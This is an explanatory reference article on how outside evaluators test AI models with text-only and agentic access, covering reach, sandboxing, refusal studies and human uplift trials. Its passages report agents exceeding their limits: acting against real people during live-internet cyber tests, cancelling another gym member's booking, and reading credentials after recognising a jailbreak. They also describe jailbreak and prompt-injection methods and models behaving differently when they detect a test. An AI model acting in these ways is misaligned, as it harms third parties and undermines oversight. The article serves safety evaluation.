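# Access for outside evaluators of AI models: text-only and agentic testing

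## What outside evaluators do, and the two ways they are given a model

Third-party evaluation is testing of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that built it. The testers check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it lies or cheats while doing a job, and whether the protections against misuse work. A company can give them access to the model in two ways. With text-only access, the model returns only text, including code, and a person must carry out any resulting action. With agentic access, the model uses software tools in a loop and carries out actions itself.

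### Who the evaluators are

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do outside evaluations of AI models, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside verification. Three private evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how far an AI can carry out substantial, general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity.

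Those descriptions follow *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Its analysis of access leaves out government regulators, but it describes two government institutes that do much the same work as the private evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems.

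The two institutes sometimes test models together. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI argued in October 2024 that a state tester can draw on national security expertise when it designs a test, which a nonprofit mostly cannot do.

### Why developers use them

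Companies already test their own models and know them better than any outside evaluator will. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest account of what they want from outsiders and lists three functions.

The first is confirmation, in which the outsider checks the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining the argument from the results to the claim that the model is safe. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for doing AI research by itself, those tests are the ones worth repeating. If the developer has tested the model's knowledge of pathogens, a reviewer with the right background might point out that the questions measure general microbiology and are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

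The second function, robustness, comes from using different methods. METR has its own task suites for autonomous research, and Apollo has its own techniques for detecting scheming. A conclusion is stronger if several groups reach it by different methods. This function also includes adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguards with the tricks an attacker would use. The third function, supplementation, is closer to hiring help than to checking the developer's claims. For example, a developer short of biosecurity specialists brings some in to design tests.

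In the developers' view, as set out by the Forum, outside assessments complement internal ones and do not replace them, and developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they judge most useful. One reason to want more than this, given by Hurel and colleagues, is that commercial pressure and the pace of work can leave a well-meaning company with blind spots. NPR reported that no law yet requires third-party evaluation, though signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to giving external evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. In September 2026 six large US companies also pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has announced a partnership for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

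### Four kinds of assessment

Hurel and colleagues give four examples of what evaluators do, citing the approach that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published in February 2024.

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model without added safety measures can enable large-scale harm. The usual worries are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and dangerous operations the model could run by itself. AISI, for instance, has tested seven language models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) to see how much of a long attack each could complete.

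A propensity assessment tests what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives or flatters its user, games the scoring of its task, or sabotages the work. In April 2026, AISI reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A model can easily have a harmful capability without the propensity to use it, as when it is able to write malware but never does so unasked. A model that cheats all the time may also be too weak for the cheating to matter much.

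Safeguard testing examines a model's protections. Testers try jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in an email or document that the model processes. In February 2026, AISI announced that it had an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Breaking a model's safeguards does not establish how dangerous the model is, and effective safeguards can conceal how capable it is.

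Finally, human uplift evaluations try to measure how much the model would help a malicious person carry out a harmful task in real life. In practice, evaluators compare people who have the model with people who do not.

### Model, system, scaffold, tool

Evaluators often say "the model" when they mean the larger system that contains it. In the RUSI paper's definition, a model is the trained neural network, with its architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training. A system is an application built on that model, including its interface, data pipelines, safety filters and the setting in which people use it. One model can underlie many systems with different risks. For example, a chatbot for schoolchildren and a coding assistant with access to a bank's servers may run on identical weights.

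A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A tool is a function that the scaffold can carry out at the model's request, such as running a command, searching the web or sending a message. A model and its scaffold together form an agent, which is a kind of system. Test results apply to that combination, because the same model may do better or worse with a different scaffold. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on evaluation, told NPR that there are more sources of variation each time testing expands, from a model to a system to several agents at once.

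### One request, both ways

In a harmless example, a school has twelve files of rainfall readings, one per month, and a teacher wants a bar chart of the monthly totals.

With text-only access she types the request, and the model writes back a short program and a sentence on how to run it. Nothing on her computer has changed yet. She reads the program, decides it looks sensible, copies it into a file and runs it. It crashes on July, because whoever typed up July used commas for decimal points. She pastes in the error message, the model writes a corrected version, she runs that, and she has her chart. If the program had included a line that deleted the original files to tidy up, she might have caught it. (She might not have. But she had the chance, and the deletion would have needed her hand.)

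Now give the model a scaffold with one tool, a command line. The loop goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the teacher's request and a description of the tool.
2. The model writes a plan: look at the files, write a program, run it, check the chart. It then writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and the command. Its first command is to list the folder.
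3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result, twelve file names, to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model reads the result and writes another call. Some turns later the program crashes on July, so the model opens the July file, finds the commas, rewrites the program and runs it again.
5. Once the chart exists, the model writes an ordinary answer with no tool call in it, and the loop stops.

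The teacher typed one sentence. If a tidy-up command deleted her readings on the fourth turn, they were gone before she could look.

In both text-only and agentic testing, the model takes in text and puts out text. The difference is what happens to its output. Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from having outside effects. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the program running the test stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* adds that the main program handles the tool call, but the risky part of the work, such as running shell commands or Python code, very often needs its own isolated environment. The evaluator therefore controls the software that connects the model's text to any effect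 in the world, and can have it carry out a command, refuse it, confine it, or fake the result.

### Five steps of reach

Reach means the systems, networks and accounts that a tested agent can affect. This reference uses its own scale of five increasing levels of reach, and no standards body has adopted it.

1. Text only. The rainfall program sits on the screen until a person runs it. Question sets belong here: the model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers.
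2. Tools with simulated results. The model writes tool calls but nothing runs. A script or a second model makes up a plausible reply, so the agent gets a list of twelve files from a folder that does not exist. By the account of AI Tech Connect, a secondary source, AISI used a second model in this way in a 2026 study of whether an AI research assistant might quietly damage safety work.
3. Real tools in a sealed sandbox. Commands run and files change, but the sandbox has no connection to anything outside. At worst the agent wrecks a copy of the rainfall data.
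4. A sandbox with filtered network access. The agent can reach a short list of outside addresses. It could download a charting library, say, but not email the chart to anyone.
5. Live internet or real accounts. The agent can go wherever a person at a keyboard could go, and with a login it can post, buy or send.

The upper three steps correspond to ordinary settings in evaluators' software. According to *Isolation Levels*, METR's guide to its test platform, every sandbox starts with no internet access and cannot reach other tests. The person running the test can allow named hosts, such as only the two that supply Python packages, or allow full internet access with a one-line setting. AISI chose live internet access for its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in July 2026 some agents used this access to act against real people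 and organisations.

The nearest published counterpart to these steps is the protocol that accompanies AISI's sandboxing toolkit, which CAISI, METR and Apollo have adopted with AISI's help. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), network (what it can contact) and host (how hard it is to break out of the sandbox into the machine running it). The five steps combine the first two and leave out the third. This is a limitation because the steps describe only the access the evaluator means to allow, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox has more. For this reason, METR's strict setting removes privileges from the programs in the sandbox and keeps them away from the operating system kernel that other sandboxes share.

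Even a sealed sandbox can leave a model with network access, because some model providers run tools such as web search and code execution on their own servers, where the evaluator's network rules do not apply. An evaluator who turns on the provider's web search gives the model internet access, even if the sandbox blocks it. METR advises treating such tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them. Product names don't reliably show what a model can access either. CSC's *AI Threat Glossary*, published by the Isle of Man government, points out that some "assistants" only generate text while others connect to apps and data.

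### Reach and depth

Depth is a separate matter: how much of the model's inner workings the evaluator can see or change. Evaluators speak of three degrees.

- Black-box access: the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else.
- Grey-box access: she also gets some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own data.
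- White-box access: she gets the full internals, including the weights, the architecture and the activations (the network's internal signals as it works).

Each degree of access includes the one before it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The paper adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and the company's internal test results. Hurel and colleagues instead count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Separating them is more useful, since a company could share its documents and withhold the weights, or the reverse. In practice, outsiders often get only black-box access through an API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another, and the developer decides whether they get more.

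Any depth of access can be combined with any reach. A researcher with the full weights might record a model's activations while it answers written chemistry questions. This test is white-box and text-only, so the model cannot act on anything. Another evaluator might have only an API key, but write a scaffold on her own computer that lets the model use a web browser on the open internet. Although she cannot see inside the model, hers is the only one of the two tests in which the model could harm people outside the test.

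The RUSI paper conflates the two in one place. It grades every type of access from AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-, grey- and white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) is the source of these levels. Under "environment and scaffolding", the RUSI paper puts code execution at AL2, the grey-box level. This makes some sense if the developer supplies the computing environment, because letting a visitor run code on company machines is a bigger concession than answering queries. It is misleading if evaluators bring their own scaffold, as AISI and METR can with the software described above, because they then need only black-box access to run an agent that executes code. A testing agreement that specifies only "grey-box access" leaves open whether the agent may go online.

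## Choosing between text-only and agentic testing

An evaluator first has to decide what access to ask for. To do this, she should write down the claim she wants to test and how the harm would occur. "The model is dangerous in cybersecurity" is too vague, because it could mean that the model explains break-ins well or that it carries them out, and those require different tests.

### Two paths to harm

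A model can contribute to harm through a person who follows its advice. For example, a man might ask a chatbot how to make a poison, then buy the ingredients and mix them with his own equipment and skill. A model can also cause harm through its own actions, without a person carrying them out, as when an agent with access to a company's files deletes them or sends customer records to a stranger.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) draw a similar distinction between human misuse and AI systems that act autonomously in misaligned ways. Their distinction depends on who wants the harm, whereas the choice of access depends on who carries out the steps. If a criminal orders an agent to break into a hospital's network, a human is misusing the model, but the agent carries out the break-in, and no written answer can establish whether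 it would succeed.

The least sufficient reach for a claim is the lowest level of access at which the harmful step, or a fair copy of it, can happen during the test. Some examples:

| Claim | Who carries out the harmful step | Least sufficient reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model tells a novice how to make a poison | A person | Text only |
| An agent would fetch a patient's records for someone with no right to them | The agent | Tools with simulated results |
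| An agent can break into a network of a given design | The agent | Real tools in a sealed sandbox that holds a copy of the network |
| An agent can assemble an attack tool from public software packages | The agent | A sandbox that can contact only the package hosts |
| An agent can trace a private person through what is online about them | The agent | Live internet |

Evaluators can use simulated tools to test what an agent would try, but they need commands that really run to test what it can do. If a script makes up the replies, the script's author has already decided which attacks work. Agentic access adds nothing to tests of a model's advice to novices. Running commands in a sandbox can't show whether an untrained person would manage the laboratory work, so evaluators need uplift trials for that.

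The choice also depends on the product. Suppose that instead of a plain chatbot, the man with the poison would use a chemistry agent that looks up compounds and plans reactions. He would still do the mixing, but the evaluator would have to test the text that the agent returns.

### A ten-step task

Estimating how a model would do on a whole job from written tests of each step can give badly wrong results, as an example with invented numbers shows.

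Suppose a job such as setting up a web server on a blank computer has ten steps that must all go right, and a model gets 90% of such steps right. An agent working alone would finish the job with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A person who does the job from the model's written instructions can check each one before acting. If she catches and corrects half the errors, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 5%, and she finishes all ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But she may also make mistakes of her own, such as misreading a setting. If she does so on 10% of the steps, each step goes right 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, and her chance of finishing falls to 21%. If her own error rate is above about 5%, the model is more likely to finish the job alone.

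An agent can also start again with little effort. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% chance of at least one success. The fumbling person would have a 69% chance over five attempts, but she would have to do the whole job each time.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, that the attempts are independent, and that errors are never corrected, but none of this holds in real tasks.

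- **Steps.** If the model's errors all fall in the same one run out of ten, it still gets 90% of steps right but finishes 90% of its runs. Uneven difficulty works the other way. With nine steps at 98% and one at 18%, the average is still 90%, and the agent finishes only 15% of the time.
- **Attempts.** Repeated runs use the same model on the same task, so they tend to fail in the same place. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, warn that their own repeated runs are correlated for this reason. Suppose the agent can do 40% of such jobs, finishing those 87% of the time, and can never do the others. One attempt still succeeds on 35% of jobs, but five attempts succeed on only 40%.
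- **Recovery.** An agent that reads its error messages and repairs half its mistakes finishes 60% of the time with no person involved. If it repairs four in five, it finishes 82%.

The figure for five attempts also doesn't account for the consequences of failure. In a real break-in, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent a second attempt.

A score of 90% on a text-only test of single steps is compatible with finishing the whole job about 20% or nearly 90% of the time, depending on who does the work and how many tries they are allowed. To test a claim that an agent can do the whole job, the evaluator therefore has to let an agent attempt all of it.

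### Do refusals carry over from chat to agents?

The sums above concern ability. On willingness there are measurements, because several groups have put the same model through chat and agent settings.

The best-known early study is BrowserART, a test suite that appeared in 2024. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a web browser, and paired each with a chat request for the same harm. The chatbot might have to write an email that tricks someone into giving up a social security number, while the agent had to write it and send it to a named address. As a chatbot, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests. As a browser agent, it attempted 74%. The other seven models varied a lot, and agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. (These are attempts. The researchers did not score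 whether the harm would have come off.)

The researchers also tested two possible causes of the drop in refusals. Putting a very long web page before the chat request made only Gemini noticeably more compliant. Models given dummy tools but no working browser refused about as strongly as in plain chat. Neither change alone explained the drop, and the researchers suspect that refusal training included too little agentic work.

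Those models are old now, and the change does not always go in the same direction. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They took 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly, and had a second model rewrite each one over up to four rounds. The rewrites got the bare model to comply with 15 of the 38 requests (39%). They then inserted those 15 successful prompts at 29 points in a recorded run of a six-agent sales-analysis system. On average, the prompts worked 57% of the time as user messages and 40% as tool results.

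The 57% is a fall from 100%, not a rise from 39%, because the agent tests used only prompts that had already succeeded against the bare model. The evidence that agents are weaker comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers took 15 requests that had failed against the bare model and rewrote them with the agent's full context in view. On average, 46% succeeded at points where the agent was using a tool and 37% elsewhere. But these attacks had five rounds, compared with four for the bare model, and could be tried in 29 places. A longer attack on the bare model might have found some of the "agentic-only" weaknesses. Successful prompts also lost 50–80% of their effect when the researchers reused them, and all of these results come from one sales assistant.

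The most direct comparison so far is *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026). Lee, Sriram and Erichson sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a scaffold and then inside each of five scaffolds built for scientific work. They tried each no-scaffold request three times and counted it as compliance if any answer was harmful. With a scaffold called DrugAgent, GPT-5.2's compliance rose from 2% to 72%. The same scaffold raised compliance by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna, but did not raise it for GPT-6-Luna. With another scaffold, STELLA, all four models complied at the same rate as without a scaffold or slightly less often.

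On plain requests, the newest model, GPT-6-Luna, no longer showed a gap between testing with and without a scaffold. The gap returned under an adaptive attack, which rewrites the request in light of each answer. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 8–30% with one. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%, but one scaffold lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 by 20 percentage points. A model judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether they would work. The researchers don't yet know which part of a scaffold is responsible for these differences.

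*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares what models write with the tool calls they make. Five open-weight models received matched requests in finance, health, education and law, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10–52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available, depending on the model. No tool calls were executed, so the models had about as little reach as an agentic test can give them. The requests in the version with tools also named the tools, so either the change in wording or the access to tools could have caused the difference.

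A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six frontier models mock tools and mostly jailbroken requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these calls may be innocent, since a model might decline only after seeing what the data is. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a third of the harmful calls by open-weight models came with a genuine refusal in the same turn.

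The models' internal activity may be part of the explanation. Researchers can find a pattern in it that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), this pattern scored 0.927 on chat inputs but only 0.740 on the same model's agent inputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The weaker signal can't be the full explanation, though. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, only a minority of unsafe calls went away in four of their five models, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all.

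Refusals can carry over, however. *Before Retrieval Begins* also includes a small pilot in which training on written refusals alone made some models issue fewer harmful calls without impairing the harmless ones. Still, an evaluator can't assume that refusals have carried over, or predict the size of the gap from the chat result.

### Two ways to be wrong

A text-only test can miss what an agent would do. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 without a scaffold resisted on 49 of 50 requests, but inside two of the science scaffolds it failed on 30.

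A model may fail an agentic test only because its scaffold is weak, and evaluators may mistake that failure for safety. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws in software. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. They therefore argue that tests establish only a lower limit on what a model can do.

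Underestimating a model's abilities may be a worse error when testing for autonomous harm. If the danger is a human attacker, evaluators need only match what humans can get out of the model. But a misaligned agent acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

The same mistake is possible with refusals, because an agent that makes no tool calls can't make a forbidden one. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Command R looked the safest with tools, making a call on only 11% of harmful requests. But all of those calls were unsafe, and it used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same thing with larger models. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least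 one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

Claude's record still has some value, because declining to use the tools is often the right response to a harmful request, and Claude raised no false alarms on legitimate ones. DeepSeek V3.2's score is more clearly misleading. Its rate of safe runs rose from 21% to 50% when the instructions *encouraged* tool use, apparently because it used its tools less.

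It takes little effort to test the agent on harmless tasks of the same kind first. Kumar and colleagues required each browser agent to complete ten harmless tasks. Agents built on SeeAct, another popular scaffold, couldn't complete all ten, so the researchers left their results out. Including them would have made some failures look like refusals. Evaluators should also report refusals, failed attempts and runs with no tool calls separately, since a single "safe" percentage combines all three.

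### Starting with the least reach

The sensible rule is to start at the lowest level of reach that can test the claim, and go higher only if the result doesn't settle it. The main reason is safety. An agent with simulated tools can't hurt anybody, whereas the agents that acted against real people during AISI's tests in July 2026 had live internet access. Tests at low reach are also cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira collected more than 17,000 runs in two days for about $120. Results are also easier to interpret when the tools return the same thing every time.

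The rule allows broader access when evaluators need it to support their claim. For 77 of the BrowserART tasks, Kumar and colleagues built imitation websites on their own machines, so an agent could post a defamatory message without anyone reading it. The other 23 tasks, which included a demonstration of cyberstalking, needed the real internet. The researchers watched those runs so that they could step in.

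The objection to text-only testing is that companies deploy agents, so evaluators must test agents with their tools, memory and permissions. ZwillGen, a law firm, makes this argument from its own practice in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026). The firm sells such tests, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it cites a good example from the news. A gym member in Australia asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found that it could cancel another member's place on the waiting list and did so, moving its own user up by one. A set of text questions is unlikely to have covered this.

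The academic studies also support the objection. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the finished agent again whenever its model, instructions, tools or control software change. Gupta and colleagues concede that, because they didn't execute the tool calls, they can't detect harm that builds up over several steps or see what happens when a tool returns a document containing hidden instructions.

Agentic testing does not require access to the open internet. Evaluators can run the product's real scaffold, with its real tools and permissions, against test accounts and copies of the services it would normally use. ZwillGen agrees on test accounts, data boundaries, prohibited actions and stop conditions before it begins testing.

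A model may act differently in a copy than in the real system. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak in its instructions and resolved not to go along with it. It then tried to read four secret credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. A model may be more reckless if it expects other safeguards to be in place, or more careful if it recognises a test, so low-reach results can err in either direction.

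Even so, a bad result at low reach is usually enough to act on. If an agent with pretend tools tries to send patient records to a stranger, the developer has a problem to fix, and nobody needs to confirm it on the live internet. The evaluator learns less from a good result. If the agent behaves well with five pretend tools, she still knows little about a product that remembers earlier sessions and reads strangers' email, so she has grounds to ask for more access. She should name the step in the path to harm that the lower level can't reproduce. For a break-in there may be no such step, because a cyber range can hold a copy of the whole network. Tracing a private person, however, requires the web itself.

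## Running a text-only test: question sets, expert probing and trials with people

The cheapest text-only test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Expert probing costs more, and a human uplift trial costs the most. The more expensive tests give evidence closer to the actual harm, because a trial measures what people manage to do with the model's help, while a question set only measures whether the model answers correctly.

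### Fixed question sets

To run a question set, an evaluator needs the questions, the answer key and API access to the model. Software marks the answers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes Amazon's use of a typical set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. Its developers filtered out sensitive information before releasing it, so an evaluator can run it without handling anything dangerous.

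But safe questions tend to be less informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge only in a textbook-like way. Epoch AI prefers the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain through lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on that test.

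The question format affects what a score means. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses blindly scores about 25%. Zhang and colleagues had models pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. A blind guesser gets that right one time in 16 with four statements, and about one time in 1,000 with ten. A score of 30% is therefore barely better than guessing in the first format but far better than guessing in the second.

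Evaluators also need to decide how to score refusals. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero. This is reasonable for measuring what a user would get, but a model that knew every answer and refused half the time would score 50%. To measure knowledge, the evaluator should count refusals separately, as in an agentic test, or ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse.

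A score is also less precise than it looks. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, distinguishes the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions from the uncertainty that comes from the model's answers varying between runs. Suppose a model gets 60% of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions right. If those questions are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% interval is roughly 55% to 65%. Asking the model each question twenty times would average out the variation in its answers, but it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions are in the set.

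A high score shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, or at least that it has seen the answers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online, and a model could have seen them in training. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that gets 60% on a standard set will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but real tasks don't come from the set. So it makes sense to use a question set as a screen. A high score is a reason to run a more realistic test, and a very low score on easy questions is some reason not to, provided the model wasn't refusing to answer.

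### Probing by experts

In expert probing, a specialist talks to the model for hours or days and follows up on whatever looks promising. A brewer testing whether a model could coach a beginner might describe a batch that has stopped fermenting, leave out the temperature, and see whether the model asks for it, which a fixed question can't test.

The evaluator needs chat access, again preferably to a helpful-only model, and enough of the specialist's time. The specialist then grades the answers on whether they are correct, whether they leave out an important step, and whether they add anything to what the person could have found without the model.

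That last judgement depends on what the model is compared with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most evaluations compare a model with web search, and considers this a suitable starting point when the would-be attackers have little training. For skilled attackers, it suggests comparing the model with specialist textbooks and technical documents that aren't on the open internet. An answer copied from such a textbook might greatly help a beginner but be useless to a professional.

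It also recommends taking other language models into account. If those models are the only baseline, evaluators could pass a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, because each may add only a little to what the previous one would already tell people. A fixed comparison, such as the web without any AI, avoids this problem.

If a specialist gets the model to produce a correct and dangerous answer, that shows the model has a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to get such an answer supports a claim of safety only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a nation state. Access that attackers lack, such as to a version of the model without safety training, can help testers, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights.

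A specialist's success doesn't show that a beginner would succeed, because specialists know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. A beginner may follow a bad instruction for a week before discovering the mistake, so evaluators have to test beginners to find out how they do.

### How to calculate uplift

In an uplift trial, the evaluator randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both the same task and the same ordinary resources, and gives one group the model. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, there are two ways to express the uplift:

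- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ / p₀

The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions. If a model raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. If it raises success from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 points. Among 10,000 people who try, the first model adds 20 successes and the second adds 2,000. Twenty extra successes would hardly matter for a prank but would be a disaster for a weapon that could start an epidemic. Evaluators should therefore report both figures, along with the success rate without the model.

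### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions. (At the average attendance of 37 sessions, this comes to more than 22,000 paid hours, which explains why such trials are rare.)

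The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that had the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the web with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants were given the goal of each task but no protocol or lesson on the equipment, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

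Three of the five tasks were core tasks, which together model the laboratory route to making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. The main outcome was success at all three. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) managed this. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), and the ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62). These results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

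The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀),

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. With a = 4 and b = 5, the terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all of it, and the standard error is 0.65. This means that the true ratio could plausibly be 3.6 times higher or lower than the one observed. If 31 and 38 people had succeeded, the ratio would have been about the same, but that factor would have been only 1.4, with no more participants.

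Hong and colleagues had planned for much more success. They expected 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. For a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement (with a one-sided test at the 5% level), the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

With their expected rates it gives 72, close to the 75 they aimed for. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take about 385 people per group. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 2,500, and an untrained person's chance of succeeding in a real attack may be below 1%. The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. So if a model had doubled the odds, the trial would probably have found "no significant difference".

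Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence above by coincidence, as the two were calculated separately.) The estimated probability that AI access helped at all is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

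Other results suggested that models helped modestly. In growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, although the researchers didn't correct for having tested several tasks. People with models also got further, with a lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, though they rarely got to the end.

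The trial is decent evidence against the claim that these models at least tripled a beginner's success on a typical laboratory task, but it is consistent with a doubling or with no effect. It also provides little evidence about a whole project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with added scaffolds and tools.

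The models are also old. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through. All three companies have since released newer models. The trial is still useful as a baseline and as a method, but it is not evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

The result looks surprising beside that of Zhang and colleagues, who tested models of the same generation and found a large effect. They had 57 novices work on biology problems on a screen, some for as long as 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

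The two ratios measure different things, answering questions correctly and keeping cells alive, and the participants also differed. The most plausible explanation for the gap is still that one of the tests required laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners lacked the knowledge to notice.

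### When the text itself does the work

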